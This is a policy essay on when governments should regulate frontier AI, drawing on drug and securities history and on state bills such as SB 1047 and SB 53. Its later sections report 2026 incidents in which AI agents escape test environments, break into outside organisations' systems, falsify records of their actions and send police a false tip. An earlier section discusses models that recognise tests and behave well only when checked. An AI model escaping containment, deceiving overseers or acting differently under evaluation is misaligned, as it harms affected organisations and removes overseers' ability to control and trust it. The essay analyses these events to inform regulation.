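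The most important assumption for policy in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few industries use the technology, so waiting never reduces what the planner learns. If people discover AI's dangers mainly by using it, they learn less during a long wait, and a small, closely watched start looks better. Acemoglu and Lensman leave such experiments to later research, and accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. Their planner also has no foreign rivals and controls only where the technology is used, which would not help if an AI model escaped during testing. In a different economic model, the economist Joshua Gans finds that liability after harm often works better than early restrictions.

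### The case for waiting

The best-known defence of waiting is *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) by the policy analyst Adam Thierer. He argues that people should normally be free to try new technologies without permission, and that governments should deal with problems as they appear. He thinks officials who make policy out of fear of the worst outcomes also prevent the best ones. According to Bullock (2026), applying this view to AI would limit governments to enforcing existing laws and helping the industry regulate itself with tools such as voluntary standards.

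The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to "preemptive regulation" that treats AI as harmful until somebody proves otherwise. It argues that such rules could block harmless products and might be out of date before they took effect. It prefers narrow rules against specific harms, and only where existing law doesn't cover them.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which also favours free markets, turns this into a procedure in *Rules for Robots*. It asks officials to show that a problem exists, define the result they want, list alternative solutions and rank them. A few alarming anecdotes aren't enough to show that a problem exists, because it has to be substantial and usually systemic. Officials should also look for the cause. If a facial recognition system often misidentifies people of one race, reviewers could correct each mistake by hand, but fixing the training data would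 be better.

Waiting for evidence before regulating makes sense for harms that a country can observe, measure and repair. A biased hiring tool leaves records, a court can compensate the applicants, and the employer can replace the tool. In such cases, a hasty rule might do more damage than a year's delay.

The case for waiting for evidence is much weaker when a danger could cause harm before anyone has demonstrated it. CEI accepts that existential risks may need more aggressive measures once somebody has shown the danger to be large enough. But if only past harm counts as a demonstration, a government that follows this rule can never prevent the first disaster. So a lot depends on what else counts as evidence and who has to produce it.

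### Rules that produce evidence

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" and asked three experts, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, to help the state develop one. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), counts simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harms already observed. It argues that the science of testing AI is too young for the standards of medicine, where a regulator can ask for a randomised trial.

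They mainly recommend making developers reveal more. The government should set standards for what companies publish about their data, safety practices and tests, and outsiders should be able to verify the claims. That means legal protection for independent testers and for employees who report dangers. A reporting system would collect reports of harms that appear after release. Lawmakers should also be able to change the thresholds that determine whom the rules cover, or replace the measure those thresholds use. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill, but SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, adopted much of this approach.

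Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demands for evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing. They argue that the existing evidence is biased towards some dangers and away from others, partly because companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published an account of how its Bing chatbot came to threaten some users in February 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no record of a harm that has never happened before.

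The three also compare recent arguments about AI with the tobacco industry's defence. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer, a doctor urged Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that an industry can use calls for research to gain time, but not that the evidence on AI is as strong as the evidence on tobacco was. A company with selfish motives can still be right that a danger is unproven.

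The more useful part of the paper distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, while process regulation governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a bad reason to postpone a label, because the label reduces the ignorance.

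The invented example supports this once we drop its assumption that the government learns at no cost whether the danger is real. If it learns nothing in the first period, it must have the rule in place in the second even when the danger is imaginary, since a 20 percent chance of losing 200 is worse than paying 10. If a real danger strikes early 30 percent of the time, acting now then costs 20 instead of 12, and waiting costs 21.4 instead of 13.4. Knowledge saves 8 in both cases, so any disclosure duty that provides it for less than 8 is worthwhile.

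Casper and colleagues list 15 such policies. They include requiring developers to register their frontier models, pay for outside risk assessments, document how they would shut a system down and report serious incidents. In February 2025 the United States had only one of the 15 fully in place, a government institute for AI safety. Three states have since enacted several of the others.

Requiring every developer to document its risks would also reverse a bad incentive. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put worries about a product in emails, because an injured customer's lawyer could use them in court. With that requirement, a company would gain less by keeping quiet. Casper and colleagues would let courts compare a defendant's records with those of its peers, so sparse records would themselves look suspicious.

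Opponents fear that disclosure will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is the purpose of evidence. That is fair, although legislators can also misread evidence. A bigger problem is that the line between the two kinds of regulation is not always clear. Registering a model takes a company an afternoon of paperwork, but an outside assessment required before release can take weeks, and officials may be able to block the release if the result is bad.

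The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was also the first author of an article that called for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues criticise that article. But disclosure is not highly committal, and both sides support it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises what AI researchers from many countries agree on, also supports it, recommending that governments set up "evidence-generating reporting" by frontier developers.

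In LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock go further and propose that governments prepare for rules they may never need. Governments would build up testing agencies, open secure channels for confidential reports from companies, and write legal definitions that an agency can update faster than a legislature can. Winter and Bullock expect this to cost taxpayers money but to burden companies very little. Their view of the burden on companies seems optimistic for compulsory testing, which is part of their proposal. But they are right that institutions take a long time to build, and a government that starts only when the danger is certain pays 40 in the example. The US testing centre's small budget suggests that little of this preparation has happened.

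### Harms too rare to leave a record

Some dangers are so rare that even good reporting would show nothing until it was too late. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Even if the risk had been one in ten on every flight, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would have been 39 percent. A catastrophe with a probability of 1 percent a year has a 90 percent chance of not happening in ten years, so ten quiet years would do little to distinguish that risk from zero.

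The legal scholar Noam Kolt applies this problem to AI. He borrows the term "black swan" from the writer Nassim Taleb for an event that has enormous effects, is hard to predict and seems obvious afterwards. Lawmakers tend to neglect such events, partly because conventional risk analysis leads them to set aside whatever looks improbable or hard to quantify. Developers also neglect these events, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

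Kolt proposes five principles. Governments should try to anticipate large harms, use several kinds of regulation that are unlikely to fail together, choose methods that can grow with the technology, keep experimenting, and give more weight to the worst outcomes than ordinary cost-benefit analysis does.

The effect of the last principle depends on how much extra weight the worst outcome gets. In the example with less frequent early strikes, the expected loss is 9.6 from waiting and 12 from acting. A government that counted the loss of 200 as 260 would find both equally good, and with any greater weight it would act. Such a weight may be reasonable for a harm that a country can't recover from. But an official who can choose the weight freely can justify almost any rule, and rules also have worst outcomes. For instance, a ban in one country might let a less careful developer elsewhere take the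 lead. Kolt's advice to use several different methods is safer, because it doesn't require anyone to guess the right weight.

### Deciding in advance what would justify action

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may still agree about what would change their minds. An if-then commitment builds on that agreement. A company or legislature states in advance that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards must be in place before work continues. A sceptic who expects no model will ever have that ability loses little by agreeing.

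The "if" is usually a capability threshold, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The threshold has to be lower than the level at which the danger begins, because developers test only from time to time. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 and can gain 10 points between tests, a threshold of 75 is too high. A model that scores 74 would pass and could reach 84 before the next test.

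Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many of which included commitments of this kind. Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks differ in which risks they cover, where they set thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one. Outsiders also had no established way to check a developer's judgment that the remaining risk was acceptable.

A legislature could enact the same structure. The rule would take effect as soon as an independent tester or an agency found that a model had crossed the threshold, without a new vote. That would remove much of the delay that makes waiting dangerous, though companies would have a strong reason to dispute every test.

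Incident reports add evidence from real use, but the raw counts can be misleading. A developer that monitors its systems closely may report 30 incidents in a year while a careless rival notices three. If regulators punish companies according to the number of reports, they discourage companies from looking for incidents. The United States addresses this problem in aviation by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it in time.

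A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. In the example, this could turn a permanent rule that costs 20 into a temporary one that costs 12. But it works well only if the legislature bases its vote on the evidence. Congress let the federal ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004 while researchers still disagreed about its effects. It also made most of the temporary surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 permanent within five years. A renewal can also be tied to a larger bill, as happened with the cybersecurity information law in November 2026.

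If Congress fails to renew a needed rule one time in ten, the expected cost of the temporary rule rises from 12 to 15.8. A government that waits also needs a vote, and if that vote fails one time in ten, the expected cost of waiting is 16.1 when early strikes are more likely. The dormant rule needs only the first vote, which makes it attractive in a country whose legislature often deadlocks.

### What happened when models reached the thresholds

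Biological weapons were the first serious test of the companies' commitments. In 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their new models would help novices make such weapons. They released the models anyway, with extra safeguards. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 that May, for example, it applied stricter protections as a precaution, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

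The commitments worked roughly as intended here. Uncertainty about the danger was enough to trigger the safeguards, so the companies didn't wait for proof. A rule that required proof would have left the models with weaker protection, because nobody could prove whether the models were dangerous. But the companies made the decision themselves, and the safeguards they had promised didn't stop them from selling the product.

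The commitments held up less well when keeping them could become expensive. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, partly because its quick biology tests could no longer show whether the risk was high or low. It had become hard to tell whether the threshold had been crossed, just as the next step became expensive. An agency with the power to enforce the original promise could have kept Anthropic from rewriting it, but would have had the same inconclusive tests.

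The US government had the opposite problem in June, when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. It could force a company to act, but it had not published a threshold for doing so.

Evidence then came from outside the tests. By late August, according to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced within a few weeks that AI agents had got out of environments meant to contain them.

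### When a model can recognise a test

Capability thresholds depend on tests, and tests are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests. A model that can often tell when people are checking it, such as OpenAI's Astra, could behave well during the check and differently afterwards, though it isn't necessarily hiding anything.

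In the invented example, the government that acted early has to decide after the first period whether to repeal its rule. If its test misses a real danger half the time, a clean result lowers the probability of danger only from 20 percent to 11 percent. An 11 percent chance of losing 200 is still worse than paying 10, so the rule should stay, and the money spent on the test has not changed the decision. A clean result would justify repeal only if the test missed fewer than about 21 percent of real dangers.

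A failed test is more reliable evidence than a pass. If a model helps with an attack during a test, it is capable of helping with one, whether or not it detected the test. A law that ties action to evidence should therefore let one clear failure bring a safeguard into force, but require other evidence in addition to a pass before removing it.

Some of that evidence can come from people who attack a model in new ways instead of repeating a standard test. Bengio and colleagues caution that finding nothing this way doesn't mean the risk is low, especially when the attackers had little time or access. Developers can also compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in ordinary work, where there are fewer signs that it is being checked. If an unreleased model might be dangerous, that work would have to take place inside the company, with tight limits on what the model can access. A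 regulator would see the results only if the law gave it access to the company's records of internal use.

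## Do governments act only after something goes wrong?

Many people believe that regulation follows disaster. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* lists American examples. Doctors identified black lung in coal miners in the mid-nineteenth century, but the federal government didn't regulate coal dust until 1969. A court effectively ended hydraulic mining for gold in California in 1884, after miners had devastated the Sacramento Valley.

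A list like this leaves out laws that came before any disaster and disasters that led to no law. It also doesn't show what each disaster contributed. Drug law and securities law are better tests because people in both fields had proposed legislation before the harm that got it passed.

### Two drug disasters

In the autumn of 1937 more than 100 Americans, many of them children, died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a raspberry-flavoured liquid version of a new drug against infections. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The company had checked the mixture's taste, smell and appearance but not its safety, and the federal drug law of 1906 didn't require safety tests.

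The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. They recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons the company had made, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, Carol Ballentine's history of the episode for the FDA. The agency could seize the drug only because its label was false. An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one didn't. If the company had called it a solution, the sale would have been legal.

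A bill to replace the 1906 law had been before Congress since June 1933. The FDA had put together an exhibition of harmful products it had no power to stop, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. But makers of patent medicines fought the bill, and legislators argued over which agency should police advertising. It became law as the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the poisonings. Unlike the original bill, the Act required a company to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and allowed the company to sell it only if the agency didn't object within 60 days.

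That duty protected most Americans from thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women, and it left more than 10,000 children with missing limbs and other injuries. When an American company applied to sell it in September 1960, Frances Kelsey of the FDA repeatedly found the safety evidence inadequate, and each time the 60 days started again. She was still refusing when the German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961. The drug still injured at least 17 American children, partly because the American company had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called research.

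Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since December 1959, mainly about prices. His bill of April 1961 would have made companies prove that new drugs worked and license their patents to competitors after three years. Other senators had badly weakened it by 15 July 1962, when the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story. President Kennedy signed a stronger version less than three months later. Congress had dropped the patent clause, but companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval instead of letting the deadline pass.

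Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so the effectiveness test that Congress required in response wouldn't have kept it off the market. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter writes in *Reputation and Power*, his history of the FDA, that the agency's reviewers had already begun to consider effectiveness in the 1950s. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the new law had cut the number of new drugs introduced each year by more than half, though critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had happened in other countries too.

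### Wall Street after 1929

Securities law took much longer. Share prices crashed in October 1929, and by July 1932 the Dow Jones index had lost almost 90 percent of its value. A House committee later estimated that half of the $50 billion in new securities sold in the decade after the First World War had proved worthless. Congress passed the Securities Act in May 1933, 43 months after the crash, and the Securities Exchange Act in June 1934.

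By 1933, proposals to regulate the sale of securities had existed for two decades. In 1911 Kansas began requiring sellers of securities to get a state official's permission, and by 1933 every state except Nevada had a securities law. Sellers could get around these laws by mailing their offers from another state. In 1914 Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, argued for making bankers disclose what they earned from selling securities. A federal committee that had screened new issues during the First World War asked Congress for a permanent law, but Congress didn't pass the bills that followed.

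The crash alone didn't change this. Franklin Roosevelt promised to regulate securities and won the presidency in 1932. Senate hearings, led from early 1933 by the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora, then exposed specific wrongs that angered the public. For example, National City Bank's securities business had sold Peruvian bonds to ordinary investors despite its own staff's warnings about Peru's credit.

The 1933 act made companies register new securities and disclose their finances before selling to the public, and let investors sue over false statements. The 1934 act required regular reports from companies already traded on an exchange, and created the SEC to enforce both laws. The FTC had enforced the 1933 act for its first year. Unlike the official in Kansas, the SEC couldn't forbid an honestly described security just because it looked like a bad investment.

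| Harm | Earlier proposals | Time until the law | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, autumn 1937 | Federal bill of 1933 | About 8 months | Safety evidence before sale |
| Thalidomide, withdrawn in Germany in November 1961 | Kefauver's bill of April 1961 | About 11 months | Proof of effectiveness and official approval |
| Stock market crash, October 1929 | State laws from 1911, failed federal bills | 43 months | Disclosure to investors, then a permanent regulator |

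John Kingdon, another political scientist, described this pattern in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Specialists work on proposals for years, and a crisis or an election opens a brief "window" in which a proposal can pass. The law that follows a disaster therefore depends largely on the proposals already drafted.

Visible harm doesn't always lead to a law. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* But a bipartisan bill on children's safety online has stalled repeatedly, according to the Associated Press's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

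### Rules that came first

Governments have also acted before a disaster. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required a licence for commercial nuclear reactors before the United States had any. Legislators had seen what happened to Hiroshima, so they didn't need a reactor accident to take the danger seriously. However, the industry changed how it ran its plants only after the Three Mile Island accident.

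In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case they created a new disease. Two years later the National Institutes of Health set safety rules for the research it funded, and in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made similar rules binding on all laboratories there, including those at Harvard and MIT. The feared epidemic never came, and officials relaxed the rules as researchers learned more. Successful prevention is easy to overlook because, as in this case, it can be unclear whether a disaster would have happened without the rules.

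The most relevant example is the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Those duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could investigate and fine developers only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Europe therefore already had rules on cyberattacks and loss of control when OpenAI's agents broke out in July. California, New York and Illinois had also enacted their frontier AI laws by then, Illinois only a few days earlier.

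### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also got into accounts on four other services, though OpenAI found no evidence of wider effects there, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Google reported on 18 September that a Gemini model had done the same to three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Meta had also announced an escape by late August.

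An earlier breach, in June, came to light in September. An OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data had accessed three government websites, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent opened private files containing general Medicare data, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach minor.

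OpenAI also said in September that its models had unexpectedly interacted with US government websites, including those of the SEC and the Census Bureau, but hadn't obtained private information (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October, Anthropic's models tried to access government sites, and one sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone.

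### How the companies responded

The companies acted first. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

OpenAI's new controls didn't prevent another incident. On 20 September one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India. The company then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Eight days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. In October the company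 told Australian legislators that its staff could now stop training if a model used the internet in a way it wasn't supposed to.

OpenAI must have given something up to make these pauses, so they are better evidence of concern than a statement would be. But the company decided when each pause began and what it covered, and would decide when it ended. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic seem to see the limits of voluntary pauses. On 30 November they separately cited their own companies' pauses while asking for stricter rules, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026).

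### How governments responded

On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into OpenAI. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions, including why it had continued its tests after seeing signs of trouble. In *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), Mother Jones doubted that he would get answers. House members had asked OpenAI to provide its incident logs by 24 August, and a week later the company had provided only some of them.

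Hawley's subcommittee doesn't appear to have published any findings by early December, and he will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Democrats have signalled that they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The FTC is investigating the whole industry for possible harm to consumers. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September, and by mid-October it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, with demands to other companies expected later. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says the investigation began in the summer. According to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If so, the disclosure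 didn't prompt the investigation, though it may have given the FTC more to examine. The FTC has announced no violation so far.

Australia responded to one company's breach with proposals for every frontier developer. Its parliament had set up a committee on AI in August, before the government knew of the breach. In early October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee and said the company would support compulsory incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 12 October the committee recommended placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies, as Amodei had proposed a month earlier.

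On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate government review. He announced compulsory standards for frontier developers and a new regulator to enforce them. The standards would require risk assessments, incident reports and outside testing of models, according to White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the review itself advised the government only to "consider" compulsory reporting.

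According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the parliamentary committee has since published its final report, with 46 recommendations that don't themselves change the law. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that the government had planned to introduce a bill by the end of the year and expected parliament to pass it in early 2027.

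The EU already had a law to use, the AI Act. On 31 July, two days before its new powers began, it announced 38 more staff for the AI Office, which enforces the act's rules for general-purpose models, according to Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By October it had also sent requests about the summer's incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic, because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

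Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, or up to $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion.

| Response | Aimed at | Legal basis |
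|---|---|---|
| EU information requests, from 24 August | Developers of general-purpose models; later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | The AI Act, adopted before the incidents |
| Senate inquiry, from 9 September | OpenAI | Congress's power to investigate |
| FTC investigation, confirmed 30 September | The industry, beginning with OpenAI and Anthropic | Existing consumer protection law |
| Australian standards, announced 10 November | All frontier developers operating in Australia | A law that parliament has yet to pass |

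None of these four responses had produced a new binding rule by early December. The White House accord of September is voluntary.

### Was existing law enough?

Existing law let officials ask questions, but it didn't fit the incidents well. HeadTopics reports that the Medicare breach broke no current Australian law. The police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Hacking laws generally punish people who mean to break in. The main American one applies to anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation, and OpenAI says it didn't intend the attacks.

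Zephyr Teachout, a Fordham law professor quoted by the Los Angeles Times, objects that people who want to avoid responsibility often say they didn't mean it, and says investigators should find out what happened anyway. She is right that a company can be negligent without intending harm. But negligence usually leads to compensation, and a prosecutor may still need to prove intent. Australia is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent such harm, which could remove the need to prove intent. Britain has had a similar offence for bribery since 2011. A company is liable if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it can show it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

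California's SB 53 has a gap too. It requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, but the July attack caused neither. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their actions, so the attack might qualify, but the company could argue that it doesn't.

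The EU's AI act may not cover the agents' escape, because they escaped from tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including one of the act's lead negotiators, argue that its rules don't cover research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission disagrees. One of its officials said the act doesn't apply during testing, but does once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports. The courts may have to decide. The dispute shows a weakness of making rules before harm occurs. Legislators have to guess where the harm will begin, and the EU's legislators expected most of it to come from models on the market.

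American regulators are in roughly the same position as the FDA in 1937, which could act against a poison only because its label was wrong. The FTC can punish unfair or deceptive practices, and it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing material as well as records of the incidents. If a company promised more safety than it delivered, the FTC may have a strong case. A case against an equally careless company that had promised nothing would be harder, because the FTC would have to show that the carelessness itself was unfair to consumers.

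Officials also need to know that something has happened, and companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. In 1937 doctors noticed within weeks that their patients were dying. OpenAI didn't detect the June breach in Australia until August, and told the government in September through a public email inbox. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the European Commission about the July incidents before announcing them. But the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

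### How large does a warning have to be?

It's too early to conclude that the incidents of 2026 failed to produce new laws, or to count Australia's plans as a success. Less than five months passed between the attack on Hugging Face and early December, and even after the sulfanilamide deaths, Congress took about eight months to pass a law.

It's also hard to separate the effects of the incidents from what governments would have done anyway. The EU had decided two years earlier when its enforcement powers would start, the FTC had apparently begun its investigation, and Australia's parliament had already set up its committee. The incidents clearly led to Hawley's inquiry, the EU's questions about escaped agents and the Australian government's review. They probably made all these efforts more urgent, but we can't tell by how much.

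The disasters that changed American drug law did enough damage to force Congress to act, but the country could recover from them. In 1937, for example, inspectors could still collect the remaining bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide. An AI system that killed millions of people, or that nobody could shut down, would certainly get a legislature's attention, but a law passed afterwards might be of little use. The incidents of 2026, by contrast, may have done too little damage to force anyone to act.

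Suppose that each year there is a 30 percent chance of a minor AI incident, a 3 percent chance of a serious but recoverable disaster, and a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that a country can't recover from. At most one happens in any year. If governments pass a law only after a serious disaster or a catastrophe, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is 25 percent. If a minor incident is enough, that chance falls to about 3 percent.

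The figures are invented, and the second result assumes that the law passed after a minor incident would prevent the catastrophe. It might not, since the law passed after thalidomide mostly dealt with a different problem. But legislators can act on a minor incident more easily if they already have a bill ready.

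## How have lawmakers, companies and the public received the proposals?

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, two years before the incidents of 2026, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. Congress is now having many of the same arguments that California had over the bill.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down before training it. The developer would also have had to assess the risks before release and take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026, under rules from a new Board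 of Frontier Models.

Under SB 1047, developers would have sent their safety plans to the state attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). But the state could have fined a careless developer only if the carelessness caused or materially enabled a critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage, according to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. Without such a harm, it could only have asked a court for an injunction.

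People who build AI disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, opposed it. Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom later asked for advice, also opposed it. Elon Musk backed the bill although it would probably have covered his company, xAI. At least 113 current and former employees of the leading AI companies asked Newsom to sign it.

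Many opponents thought the bill would drive the industry away. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that it would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead. OpenAI (2024) feared that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. This argument is weak, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a developer that moved to Texas would still have had to comply unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

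Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. In a letter of 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the latest amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for his veto. One was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since small specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The other was that the bill applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

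Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and wanted safety protocols and proactive guardrails. He thought California might have to act alone if Congress didn't act. But he wanted any law to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

Wiener complained that Newsom, in his veto message, criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, according to a press release from Wiener's district, California Senate District 11. The two criticisms can be reconciled, because a law regulating uses could cover a small model that screens patients and exempt a large one that writes birthday poems. But Newsom didn't explain how a state could find the dangerous small models before they did harm.

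### How the states tried again

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the compute threshold but dropped most of the duties. A 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis describes it as a "light-touch approach" intended to carry out the recommendations of Newsom's experts. SB 53 left out SB 1047's proposed ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, while the 2025 committee only wanted them to disclose whether they could. The new bill also created no board to supervise developers.

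The state Senate passed an early version of the bill by 37 votes to none. Two of the bill's three sponsors, Economic Security California and the youth group Encode, had also sponsored SB 1047. Two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, and Newsom signed it that month.

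Newsom's objection to regulating by size can't have been decisive in his veto of SB 1047, because he later signed SB 53, which also doesn't cover a start-up's dangerous small model. The two bills differed in how much they required of the companies they covered.

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. They dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic said they supported the New York law but also asked for a federal one.

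But Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced in November 2025 that it would campaign against Alex Bores, one of the act's two sponsors, in his run for Congress. Brockman gave the money personally, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's support for the law was insincere. Even so, legislators in other states might well have noticed the campaign against Bores.

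Illinois then required the yearly independent audit that California had removed from SB 53. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that set out a framework for independent auditors in California. So the states have brought back one of SB 1047's main duties, but not its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

### What the companies asked for and what they opposed

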